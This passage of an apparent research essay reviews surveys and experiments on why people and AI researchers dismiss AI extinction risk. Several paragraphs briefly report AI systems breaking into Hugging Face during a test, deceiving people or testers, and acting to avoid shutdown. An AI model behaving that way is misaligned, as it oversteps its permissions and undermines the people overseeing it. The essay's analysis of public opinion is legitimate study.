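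Trippenbach and colleagues think the same bias could produce "not yet". They argue that scenarios of runaway AI progress feel unreal to people who have no intuition for exponential growth, but they rely on the general research and didn't test this with AI. The COVID-19 results are hard to apply to AI for two reasons. First, participants in the third experiment knew how fast cases were doubling, while most people have never heard a doubling time for AI, so they may underestimate its progress because they lack the number rather than because they misuse it. Second, the doubling time is open to dispute. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) puts the doubling time of AI capabilities at seven months, which would mean 32-fold growth in just under three years, and extrapolates to systems about 5,000 times as capable as GPT-4 by 2030. But there is no agreed unit of capability,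 so it is hard to say what "5,000 times as capable" would mean, and the trend could also slow down.

In forecasts, the public expects slower AI progress than specialists do. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists predicted when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median forecast was 2037 among the public, 2030 among experts and 2028 among superforecasters, who are people with outstanding forecasting records. The public also expected AI to manage three-hour tasks by the end of 2026. The evaluation group METR reported a model that did so on May 8, before the survey closed.

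Specialists' forecasts were also too low. Superforecasters had predicted 3.5 hours by the end of the year, hardly more than the public. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, with AI experts somewhat closer. Todd writes about AI for a living and was more bullish than most, but his own forecast for a hard mathematics test was also far too low. He blames this partly on reading the scores as a straight line, without fully appreciating that a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%.

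Some forecasts were accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for 2025 on that same mathematics test was 40%, close to the actual 40.7%, but the median forecast on a test of hacking skills was 20 points too low. People who try to forecast AI progress a year ahead can evidently sometimes get it right.

Events since 2023 have considerably weakened the "not yet" argument, and Siri's trouble with text messages is no longer a guide to what AI can do. One respondent wrote that AI was only rewriting information for now and wasn't near that level of concern, "Maybe in a few years". Three years later, Todd reports, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher didn't expect AI to solve an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054.

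However, "not yet" still has respectable support as a forecast about AI that surpasses people at nearly all desk work. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100 and, if so, a median date of 2050. Experts may be predicting too late a date here as well, but a person who thinks such AI is decades away is not far from expert opinion.

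Rethink Priorities was struck by how many respondents went straight from "AI can't do this today" to "it isn't a priority today". That step needs another premise, such as that there will be plenty of time to react once the danger is clear. People often leave premises out. *Why They Disagree* reports that 76% of guests' conclusions on Lex Fridman's podcast rested on at least one premise that the guest never stated. The premise these respondents left out may be true, but it is one of the main things that people worried about AI dispute.

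### "It only does what it's programmed to do"

About 30 of the 342 said that people would stay in control of AI. Most meant that AI does what people program it to do, because people make it. A few meant that governments could regulate it. Their view is not very far from that of the advocates, who also want regulation and doubt only that it will happen on its own.

The belief that AI just follows instructions is much more common than its place in the table suggests. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey of 2,519 American adults for the University of Wisconsin–Madison. In it, 41.5% at least somewhat agreed that generative AI systems, which produce text and images, "can only do what humans tell them to do". Another 33% disagreed, and 25% neither agreed nor disagreed. Those who agreed did so even though the survey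 had already told them that some AI technologies can do what they need to do without human supervision.

The belief that AI does only what it is told is easy to understand, because ordinary software works that way. A programmer writes the rules of a payroll program line by line, so if the program does something odd, someone wrote an odd rule. Developers of a language model instead write a training procedure that adjusts billions of numbers until the output scores well, and then test the result to find out what it does. Just over half of Eom and colleagues' respondents had seen AI give a wrong answer that sounded real, though they had not asked for one.

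The statement in the survey is also true in one sense, since a chatbot in 2023 did nothing until somebody typed a question. Newer systems receive a goal and choose the steps themselves, so "what humans tell them to do" covers much less of what happens. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test in 2026, people had given them the task, but the models came up with the break-in themselves. In 2023, one respondent was confident that companies could control exactly what AI does because they had managed to filter out illegal and sexual content, but that argument is much less convincing now.

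Even so, the belief doesn't always reassure people. In Eom and colleagues' survey, 69.5% agreed that the use of AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended consequences, so at least 11% must have agreed with both statements. The two views are consistent, because a machine that obeys every order is dangerous if its orders are careless or come from the wrong person.

The respondents who called AI incapable made a related mistake. Several said that it couldn't be dangerous without consciousness or emotions, but the argument for AI risk doesn't depend on either. A chess program can beat a person without wanting to win the way a person does. More capable AI hasn't refuted this objection, because the objection is about whether AI thinks and feels as people do rather than what it can do.

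Rethink Priorities notes that advocates often address points like these. If the unfamiliarity hypothesis is right, such reasons should be the most common. Yet at most 14% of those who disagreed said that AI would stay under control, wasn't capable or had no body. Including everyone who said "not yet" raises the figure to at most 36%. Most of the others either ranked AI below something else or denied that it would cause extinction, and no single fact would correct those views.

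### Sounding like a film

Only about ten people called AI risk science fiction, but more people probably thought of it that way. Some of those who flatly denied that AI would cause extinction gave no reason, and others called the idea "far-fetched" or a fairy tale. They seem to have found the claim too strange to need rebutting.

Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the term "absurdity heuristic" for people's tendency to think an event less likely the less it resembles what normally happens. The heuristic works very well most of the time. Anyone who hears that an egg has unscrambled itself should doubt it. Yudkowsky thinks it fails when what people know, or could find out, about how something works should override their first impression. Most objects fall when released, but a person who can calculate what a helium balloon will do should trust the calculation. He also thinks it fails for long-range predictions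 about technology, because what counts as normal changes too much in fifty years. In 1913, the radio pioneer Lee de Forest faced fraud charges in the United States partly for promising that radio would soon carry the human voice across the Atlantic.

De Forest's story is weaker evidence than Yudkowsky wants it to be. Anyone can list absurd-sounding predictions that came true, because people remember those. A fair test would also count the ones that failed, and there must have been a great many. Yudkowsky is also the best-known proponent of a prediction that many people find absurd, so he has good reason to think poorly of the heuristic of dismissing predictions that sound absurd.

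*Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, a blog popular with rationalists, offers no easy rule for when to stop investigating strange claims. A man who rejects evolution because monkeys obviously can't turn into humans is doing something wrong, but nobody can investigate every strange claim. A person who dismisses AI risk as absurd after ten seconds may be saving time in an ordinary way, but would be wrong to consider the question settled.

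Films make the claim that AI is dangerous sound stranger than it is. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) describes how *The Terminator* and its imitators turned the idea of superintelligent AI into a story about malevolent machines that gun people down. Writers who take the risk seriously worry more about an AI that is indifferent to people and harms them while pursuing another goal, so viewers who dismiss killer robots are rejecting a different claim.

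An AI risk scenario's resemblance to a film isn't evidence for or against it, since screenwriters choose plots because they are exciting. One respondent correctly wrote that a popular topic in fiction isn't likely to become reality just because it is popular. That is a good reply to someone who fears AI because of *The Terminator*, but it doesn't address fears based on an argument.

### Avoiding thoughts of death

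Trippenbach and colleagues also suggest that people dismiss the warning because it reminds them that they will die. They draw on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people cling to their view of the world. In a typical experiment, some participants write about their own death and others about something neutral, such as watching television. All of them later rate essays for and against their country, and those who wrote about death are supposed to favor the patriotic essay more strongly.

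The evidence for this effect has become much weaker. *Not so terrifying after all?* (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023) reports a set of failed attempts to reproduce it. *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?* (Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) combines 64 results on a more specific prediction, that the effect of a death reminder depends on which social norm people have in mind. The average effect was small to medium, but after corrections for journals' tendency to publish only successes, several of the estimates were no longer distinguishable from zero.

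A wish to avoid thinking about death also explains the answers poorly. People with that wish would be unlikely to bring up nuclear war in their answers, and one respondent wrote that climate change would make us extinct long before AI could. Trippenbach and colleagues' own test of campaign messages also suggests this, since messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about existential risk. Some people surely find the subject too grim to think about and would be unlikely to say so in a survey, but there is little reason to think this explains much of the skepticism.

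### Judging the speaker when the argument is too hard

Someone who can't judge an argument can still form an opinion of the person making it. The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo built a theory of persuasion around this, called the elaboration likelihood model. "Elaboration" means thinking a message through. People who do this take the *central route*, weighing the arguments and finding strong ones more persuasive than weak ones. Others take the *peripheral route* and rely on cues, such as whether the speaker seems expert or likable. According to Macmillan's *Elaboration Likelihood Model*, a textbook account, the route depends on a person's motivation and ability.

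*Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981) tested this on undergraduates. The students heard a case for requiring everyone to pass a comprehensive exam before graduating, an idea few students like. The researchers varied whether the arguments were strong or weak, whether students believed the case came from an expert commission or a high school class, and whether they were told the exam might start the following year or would start in ten years, long after they had left.

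People gave more weight to the quality of the arguments than to the source's expertise when the exam might affect them. When it wouldn't, the source mattered more, as a graph in Macmillan's *Effect of persuasive arguments on attitude under various experimental conditions* illustrates. Chaiken (1980) had found much the same with likability in place of expertise. People with a stake in the issue changed their minds more when they got six arguments rather than fewer, whether or not they liked the speaker. For those without a stake, a likable speaker was more persuasive and extra arguments made no difference.

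Many people think the danger from AI is decades away, so they have little motivation to work through the arguments. If they have never heard why a machine might resist being switched off, they may not be able to follow them either. They will probably judge a warning by who seems to be behind it. They may accept it from a scientist they admire and dismiss it from a billionaire they dislike.

Unfamiliarity could therefore lead people to dismiss AI risk without holding any false belief about AI, because they rely more on their view of the messenger. It could lead others to accept the risk for the same reason. In an earlier Rethink Priorities survey, 59% of Americans agreed with the statement on extinction and 26% disagreed. Many of those who agreed had probably studied the arguments no more than those who didn't agree.

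The experiments are limited as evidence about AI because they used low-stakes issues and varied how much people cared rather than how much they understood. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) also questioned whether there are two routes. They treat a speaker's expertise as one more piece of evidence, which people use when it is easier to take in than the arguments. On that view, the woman who goes by the source is thinking in the same way as someone who reads the papers, but with the evidence she can handle.

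Opinions that people form from cues should also be easier to change. A First Look, a companion site to a communication textbook, notes that the peripheral route has less impact than thinking a message through. Many of the people whom the Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed twice in 2026 changed their answers within four months. This fits that prediction, but people who were guessing would have done the same.

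## Do people who know less about AI worry less?

People who know less about AI sometimes worry less, depending on what they don't know. In one American survey, people who knew little about what AI can do were much less likely than others to see extinction as a reason not to build it. In another, people who rated their own knowledge low were about as worried as those who rated it high. In a third study, people who did badly on a test of AI knowledge were more afraid. In two small studies that taught people the arguments for AI risk, most newcomers came away more worried, but an advocate helped run each one and neither had a control group.

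### Two surveys that disagree

The best evidence that people who know less about AI are more likely to dismiss its risks comes from the Future of Life Institute, which organized a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. The underlying survey, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), covered 2,000 American adults between September 29 and October 5, 2025.

Respondents first answered 16 questions about what AI could already do. Many knew that it could recommend films and translate text, and that it couldn't feel emotions or run a successful company. Just under half knew that it could deceive people, and fewer knew that it could act to avoid being shut down. People with at least 12 right answers formed the high-knowledge group (24% of the sample), those with 8 to 11 formed the moderate group (61%), and the rest formed the low group (15%).

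Respondents then read a description of "superhuman AI", which would far outperform the best people at nearly all mental work, and judged reasons for and against developing it.

| Reason | High | Moderate | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against: potential extinction of humanity | 79% | 65% | 48% |
| Against: AI becoming impossible to control | 77% | 66% | 52% |
| For: solving all major scientific challenges | 69% | 67% | 59% |
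| For: ending disease, aging and death | 55% | 60% | 55% |

The percentages are the shares who called each a good reason. The low group had about 300 people, so its 48% could be off by about six points, but the 31-point gap is far too large to be due to chance. High scorers were also more likely to expect harm, with 67% thinking it very likely that advanced AI would do significant harm if companies built it without proper safeguards, compared with 30% of low scorers.

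People who said they knew a lot about AI answered quite differently from those who did well on the test. Of those who claimed advanced or expert knowledge, 46% supported unrestricted development, as did 39% of daily AI users and 39% of low scorers. Bryson Gillette published no separate extinction figures for self-rated experts or daily users, so they are known to resemble low scorers only in their views on development and regulation.

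Clearer Thinking, a website that publishes tools for better reasoning, surveyed 403 Americans in the same month and found almost no link. Travis M. explains in *Study Report* that participants rated their own knowledge of AI and then their concern about 16 issues, on a scale from 0 to 4. The issues included low-quality AI content, job losses, weaponized drones and superintelligence. The correlation between self-rated knowledge and average concern was −0.06. Given the sample size, the true figure probably lies between −0.16 and 0.04, so any link is weak. Only ten participants called themselves experts and only one claimed to know nothing, so people at either extreme could still differ from the rest.

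### Feeling knowledgeable and being knowledgeable

Both surveys can be right, because people's ratings of their own knowledge are a poor guide to what they know. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 45% of high scorers described their knowledge as basic, compared with 35% of low scorers. A librarian who has read about how developers train language models may realize how much she doesn't know, while her nephew, who uses a chatbot for his homework, may feel that he has mastered the subject. If many people misjudge themselves like this, a study of self-ratings could miss a large effect of real knowledge on worry.

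Clearer Thinking's measure of concern was also broad. It averaged people's worry about 16 issues, only one of which was superintelligence, so a one-point rise in worry about superintelligence alone would raise a person's average by only 0.06. People who worried more about one issue also tended to worry more about the others. The average therefore mostly measures general unease about AI, which can be high in someone who worries about scams and deepfakes but thinks that extinction is nonsense.

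### How much of the gap is indifference?

Low scorers in the Future of Life Institute's survey gave less weight to nearly everything it asked about, including AI's benefits. Curing diseases was a good reason to develop "expert-level" AI, which would match skilled professionals, according to 91% of high scorers but only 68% of low scorers. Since hardly anyone opposes curing diseases, many low scorers probably had no firm opinion on these questions or weren't paying much attention, and such people would pass over the risk of extinction too.

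The published percentages allow a rough estimate of how much indifference contributes to the gap on risks. For superhuman AI, high scorers endorsed the six benefits an average of 8 percentage points more often than low scorers, and the six risks 25 points more often. If indifference lowers both kinds of answer equally, it explains about a third of the gap on risks. For expert-level AI, the average gaps were 11 points on benefits and 18 on risks, so under the same assumption indifference explains more than half of the gap on risks.

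Careless clicking alone can't explain the extinction result. Two of the six possible answers counted as calling something a good reason, so a person clicking at random would pick one of them a third of the time. If half of the low scorers did this and the other half answered like the moderate group, about 49% of low scorers would have called extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI, close to the actual 48%. But only 58% would have called curing diseases a good reason to develop AI, and 68% actually did.

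A bigger problem is that the test partly measured awareness of risk. Someone who knows that AI can deceive people and act to avoid being shut down has already accepted part of the case for AI risk, and gets two points for it, enough to move from the middle of the moderate group into the high group. An informed skeptic who had read about AI systems resisting shutdown in experiments, but thought the experiments too artificial to count, would lose a point for saying that AI couldn't yet do this. We should therefore expect people with higher scores to worry more about losing control of AI.

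The groups also differed in age, education and politics. Nearly half of the high scorers were 55 or older, and 53% had a college degree, compared with 22% of the low scorers. The low scorers were more likely to be young or Republican. Bryson Gillette did not adjust for these differences, so some of the apparent effect of knowledge may be due to age or party.

The Future of Life Institute wants the public to worry about superhuman AI and had a say in what the survey counted as knowledge. Before answering, respondents also read that supporters expect "enormous benefits" and critics warn of "extreme risks". Everyone saw the same text, but careful readers would both absorb more of the warning and score higher on the test. Even so, the gap is too wide to attribute entirely to the sponsor. It would be worth repeating the survey without the two questions on deception and shutdown.

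Nor were most of the low scorers dismissive. About 70% of them were concerned about AI's long-term effects on society.

### A different test gives the opposite result

Marketing researchers found that people who know less about AI are more willing to use it and also more afraid of it (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025, *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*). They tested people's knowledge with multiple-choice questions about where AI is used, how it works and how to use it well. In one study, 234 undergraduates took such a test and said whether they would use a chatbot for four writing assignments, including a poem. Students with lower scores were more willing to use one.

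Most people expect those who know less about AI to worry more. In four informal polls, between 64% and 74% of respondents predicted that people who know more about AI would want to use it more. All 36 executives at a European insurance company said they would aim their AI products at knowledgeable customers.

Tully and colleagues think that AI seems like magic to people who don't understand it. A person who doesn't know how a program can predict which jokes are funny may imagine that it has a sense of humor, and feel awe. Someone who knows about pattern matching is less amazed. Their data fit this account. Low scorers were more likely to agree that AI seems magical, and this partly explained their greater interest in it. But when a task didn't seem to require anything distinctively human, high scorers were more interested.

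In the study most relevant to AI risk, 1,000 participants took a 17-question test about AI and rated how much they feared that AI would turn against humans, make people obsolete, take away their humanity or leave them unable to connect with each other. Low scorers were slightly more fearful. On average, people who scored five points lower on the test were less than half a point higher on the seven-point fear scale.

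This doesn't contradict the Future of Life Institute's result, because the two tests measured different knowledge. One mostly covered how AI works and how people should use it, while the other covered what AI can already do, including things its makers don't want it to do. Learning that a chatbot predicts words makes it seem less uncanny, but learning that one has lied to its testers probably makes it seem more so.

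The outcomes also differ, because fear is a feeling and calling extinction a good reason not to build something is a judgment. An engineer may feel no dread when she uses AI and still think a small chance of extinction is reason enough to stop building it. The fear scale also combined fear of a machine revolt with fear of loneliness, and low scorers may have been thinking mainly of loneliness.

Studies of general attitudes mostly support the marketing researchers. Guingrich and Graziano's *P(doom) versus AI optimism* found that people with more affinity for technology had more favorable views of AI's large-scale impact. Most of the 402 American participants disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world" (Hedrih, 2026, *Most Americans don’t fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*). But the data date from June 2023, long before the rise in concern of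 2026. Affinity for technology also mainly means enjoying new gadgets and wanting to understand them, so people who have it may still know little about AI.

*Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?* (Jovančević, Cvetković and colleagues, 2026) analyzed answers from 472 people in Serbia. Those with higher AI literacy were more likely to see ChatGPT as a useful assistant and learning tool, but a negative attitude to AI in general was what predicted concern that it was an existential threat. Knowledge seems to have been more closely linked with how useful people found ChatGPT than with whether they thought it dangerous.

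### Teaching newcomers the arguments

The surveys so far show only correlations. A better test is to teach people the arguments for AI risk and see whether they change their minds. On March 11, 2026, about 180 people came to a talk at Harvard by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author, with Eliezer Yudkowsky, of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares made his case for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. One was that language models learn from human writing, which might make them better than earlier kinds of AI at understanding what people value. The audience asked questions for the last 13 minutes.

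Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, matched the estimates that 89 attendees gave before and after a talk. Attendees estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment, and were told to assume that AI companies would go ahead largely unimpeded.

| How much they had heard of the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
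|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers to the topic changed their estimates most, as the unfamiliarity hypothesis predicts, but they hadn't been dismissive before the talk. Their initial estimates were similar to those of people who had heard a lot, and the median for the whole audience was between 40% and 60%. Afterwards, people with less exposure tended to give higher estimates than those with more. The self-described experts weren't the most worried when they arrived, which suggests that knowing the arguments isn't enough to make people worry.

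The audience makes this hard to generalize. Someone who has barely heard of AI risk but spends an evening at a talk on a book with that title must be unusually open to the idea. People who think the idea is ridiculous mostly stayed at home, and theirs is the reaction that matters here. Before the talk, 93% of the 89 already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

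There was also no comparison group. Some people may have raised their estimates because they had just heard a persuasive speaker and were then asked the same question again, and the rise may have faded within a week. Only two of the ten self-described experts changed their answer, and ten people are too few to support much of a conclusion. A skeptic's talk might have moved the newcomers just as far in the other direction, because people who have heard little about a subject have less reason to stick to their first guess.

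Kestin and Soares also compare their audience with two earlier groups who responded to the same statement about making extinction risk a priority. In a July 2023 poll, 70% of American voters agreed, compared with about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates surveyed in 2024. The surveys were months apart and used different methods, but the students are very unlikely to have known less about AI than the average voter.

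Shorter lessons also seemed to raise concern in an earlier pilot study. For *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson gave each of 100 Americans one of four short texts and asked whether it had changed how concerned they were about catastrophic risks from AI. After about three minutes, 79% said they were more concerned, 19% reported no change and 2% were less concerned. Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, concluded from conversations with friends and family that skepticism comes from not understanding the risks rather than from disagreeing with them.

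His study can't show that, because he asked people whether they had changed their minds instead of measuring their views before and after. Anyone who has just read an alarming text can guess which answer the researcher hopes for. Twenty of the 100 participants were his friends and relatives, who would have felt even more pressure to give that answer.

The four texts raised concern by different amounts, although the differences were small enough to be due to chance. A story about people gradually losing control of AI raised concern most, by an average of 1.88 on a scale where 3 meant "much more concerned". A text saying that experts were worried scored 1.52. The text that explained why AI systems might take instructions too literally and seek power scored lowest, at 1.24, and took people almost twice as long to read as the one about experts.

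The text with the most argument did not do best, so readers may have been relying on the say-so of experts, or on how easily they could picture the story, rather than on the argument itself. That would fit the experiments on persuasion, in which people with little at stake gave more weight to the source. If so, a rise in concern after a lesson doesn't prove that anyone has understood the argument.

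### Learning about AI in general

People learn about AI from news of its achievements much more often than from a lecture on extinction. In *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, Nikolova and Angrisani (2025) randomly divided 1,491 American adults into two groups in the spring of 2024. One group read about AI in language, medicine and dating, with one paragraph on each. The other read about non-AI scientific advances in the same fields. Everyone then said how much they trusted each advance.

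People trusted the AI advances less in all three fields. The gap was small in medicine, where the AI text described a program that detects cervical cancer, and very large in dating, where it described chatbots that act as romantic partners. In language, where the AI text was about the models behind ChatGPT, fear explained more of the distrust than excitement, understanding or expected benefits did. How much people said they already knew made no difference to the results.

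Despite the paper's title, the experiment can't show that learning about AI lowers trust in it. Every participant was given something to read, so there is no way to tell whether reading lowered the AI group's trust in AI. The texts also differed in more than whether they involved AI. The second group's paragraph on dating explained the role of brain chemicals in romantic love, which few people have reason to distrust. The experiment does show that people who read good news about AI don't automatically warm to it, even when the news comes from reputable outlets. It included no question about catastrophe.

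### Moved by an argument, but not to act

Extinction does poorly as a campaign message. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Participants saw four messages at a time, 15 times, and picked the ones most and least likely to make them do something, such as sign a petition or contact their representative. Messages about jobs did best, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last. Among people aged 18 to 24, existential risk came fourth.

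This test measured something different from the Harvard talk and Wilson's pilot, though their results seem to conflict. A forced choice between messages produces a ranking, and a theme can come last and still have some effect. People also chose what would make them act rather than what they believed. A father might accept that AI could end humanity and still be quicker to sign a petition about chatbots that befriend his daughter. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves cite polls in which around 60% of people are concerned about losing control of AI.

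A one-line message also teaches people almost nothing about the arguments. They can learn from it that AI may kill everyone, but not why a machine would resist correction. The test is therefore better evidence about salience than about unfamiliarity. Salience was low outside the United States too. In June 2025, the researchers surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem.

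### When information divides people

An experiment on nanotechnology shows why average changes can mislead. In the 2000s, most Americans had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology, just as most had heard little or nothing about AI risk before ChatGPT. Surveys showed that people who had heard more about nanotechnology were more positive about it, and many scientists expected support to grow as the public learned more.

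Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and colleagues tested this in *Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology* (2009). They asked more than 1,800 Americans whether the benefits of nanotechnology outweighed the risks. Some first read two short paragraphs, one on possible benefits and one on possible risks, while others got no information. The researchers also measured whether participants favored free markets and respect for authority or equality and collective responsibility.

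People who favored markets and authority had similar views of nanotechnology to people who favored equality when neither group was given information about it. After reading the same information, the first group became more positive and the second more worried, while the average hardly changed. Kahan and colleagues concluded that people in the earlier surveys had learned about nanotechnology because they were already inclined to like new technology, not the other way around.

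The same could happen with AI. The gap that has opened between liberals and conservatives in YouGov's polls is roughly what we would expect from Kahan's result, though politicians' positions may also have caused it. Neither the Harvard survey nor Wilson's pilot included questions about values or politics, so nobody can check whether the lessons worked equally well on everyone. The audience at the Harvard book talk probably had fairly similar values, and nearly everyone there who changed their estimate raised it. In a more varied audience, some people might have raised their estimates while others lowered them.

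People's values should divide them less over AI risk than over nanotechnology, because concern about AI can appeal both to people who distrust big companies and to people who distrust rapid social change. In Clearer Thinking's October 2025 survey, political views didn't predict overall concern about AI.

### What each kind of familiarity predicts

People who have used AI tend to view it more favorably. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) reports a survey of 1,330 American adults from May 2024. After adjusting for gender, education, income, party and several attitudes to science, people who had used a tool such as ChatGPT scored about a quarter of a point lower on a seven-point scale of concern than those who hadn't, and nearly a point higher on support for developing AI further. The concern scale covered eight topics, including fake election photos, robot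 caregivers and robots becoming conscious, but not extinction.

Using AI probably doesn't calm people much. People who dislike AI avoid it, so users would be more positive than non-users even if using AI changed nobody's mind. If using it were reassuring, Americans should also have become less worried as chatbots spread, and they haven't. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that more Americans are using chatbots while views of AI tilt negative, even among younger adults.

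People who rate themselves as knowledgeable about AI tend to be more relaxed about regulation, but their self-rating may not predict their views on AI risk. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 36% of people who claimed advanced or expert knowledge thought that something would prevent superhuman AI, compared with 31% of low scorers on the test and 15% of high scorers. Some of these people may be real specialists, and AI practitioners are more optimistic than the public. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), 33% of practitioners had a favorable view of AI's long-term impact, compared with 10% of the public. However, many of the specialists whom Field surveyed barely knew a central idea in the case for AI risk. Others who claim expertise are probably just confident, and a pollster who asks only "How much do you know about AI?" can't distinguish them from the specialists.

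Knowing what AI can do has the clearest link with taking the risk of extinction from AI seriously, but the evidence comes mainly from one survey, whose sponsor has a stake in the issue. The link also seems to depend on which abilities people know about. Learning that AI can deceive its makers gives someone a new reason to fear it, unlike learning that it can detect cancer. Until recently, most Americans didn't know that AI could deceive its makers.

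*Knowing the arguments* is the kind of familiarity advocates usually have in mind, and researchers have studied it least. The little evidence there is suggests that it makes people's views firmer more than it makes them alarmed. At Harvard, people who had already heard more changed their views less, whatever they believed beforehand. The skeptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's debate heard the case for AI risk at far greater length than any book-talk audience and stayed skeptical. People who have never heard the arguments are easier to persuade than those skeptics were, but they may already be just as worried as the person trying to persuade them.

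## Why do some AI researchers dismiss the risk?

AI researchers know how the technology works, so if unfamiliarity leads some of them to dismiss AI risk, it is most likely unfamiliarity with the arguments. Many researchers barely know those arguments, at least by their technical names. But this seems to explain only a little of their skepticism, because in a large 2023 survey, researchers who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median estimate of the danger as everyone else. Researchers disagree more clearly about whether AI will remain a tool that people can switch off, and some skeptics have technical reasons to think it will.

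### How many researchers dismiss it?

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. One question was how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Kestin and Soares, who borrowed the question for their Harvard audience, give the median answer as 5% and the mean as 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high figures. At least half of those who answered gave 5% or more and so did not treat the risk as negligible, though some may have meant only "unlikely".

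A lower number became better known in April 2026, when Elizabeth Gibney's article in *Nature* on warnings of AI doom reported that only 3% of AI researchers were most worried about existential risk. The figure comes from a survey by a University College London team, described in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). The team asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted 3,718 written answers by topic. Existential risk accounted for 3.4% of them.

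The 3% therefore measures how many researchers had this risk foremost in mind, not how many believe in it. A researcher who sees a 10% chance of extinction but expects a flood of fake news next year might well write "fake news" and be counted in the other 97%. The team also put worries about alignment and control (4.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) in separate categories, though both are closely related to this debate. The three categories add up to 8.4%, or slightly less if some answers fell into two of them. Even the most common worry, malicious use, reached only 10.6%. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, answers the title question of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "Our survey suggests not". She later grants that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about control or alignment.

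Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 survey's questions and declined to answer them. He told Scientific American that many took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*). If many other skeptics refused for the same reason, the survey's 5% figure is too high. AI Impacts, the research group that ran the survey, replies in its *FAQ* that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and that 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. A tiny informal poll suggested that about a tenth of the people who didn't take part had stayed away because of their opinions.

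AI Impacts in turn points to the response rate of the rival survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, which it puts at 4%, against 15% for its own. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, and both figures for their survey are correct. They wrote to 99,516 people, of whom 7,595 (7.6%) started the survey, and they analyzed 4,260 responses (4%). In both surveys, the people who replied may differ from those who didn't.

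The London answers are also old. *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (Tech Brew, 2025) notes that the team collected them in June and July 2024, before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The 3% figure was almost two years old when it appeared in *Nature*.

More recent evidence suggests more concern among researchers. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a November survey in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. The Attack Surface, a newsletter, describes interviews with 25 researchers from leading AI companies and universities. Twenty of them ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. But many of the 25 had published work on self-improving AI, so they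 had probably thought about its dangers more than most of their colleagues.

Even specialists in AI's risks disagree about what to worry about most. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 of them each picked the three of 24 risks that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by centralization of power with 23.5%. Dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality tied at 21.6%. The five-year limit will have discouraged anyone who expects a catastrophe after 2030 from picking the risk behind it.

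Researchers are also more hopeful about AI than the public, which can look like dismissal of the risk. For *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) had 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public rate short scenarios about AI's future. The experts saw less risk and more benefit. But people can expect both great benefits and great dangers. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey by Bao, Calice and Brossard of 2,352 AI scientists, 41% of whom saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public.

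### Tool or agent?

To find the beliefs behind the disagreement, Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Of the 111 who replied, about two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry, and 9% (eight to ten people) were safety researchers.

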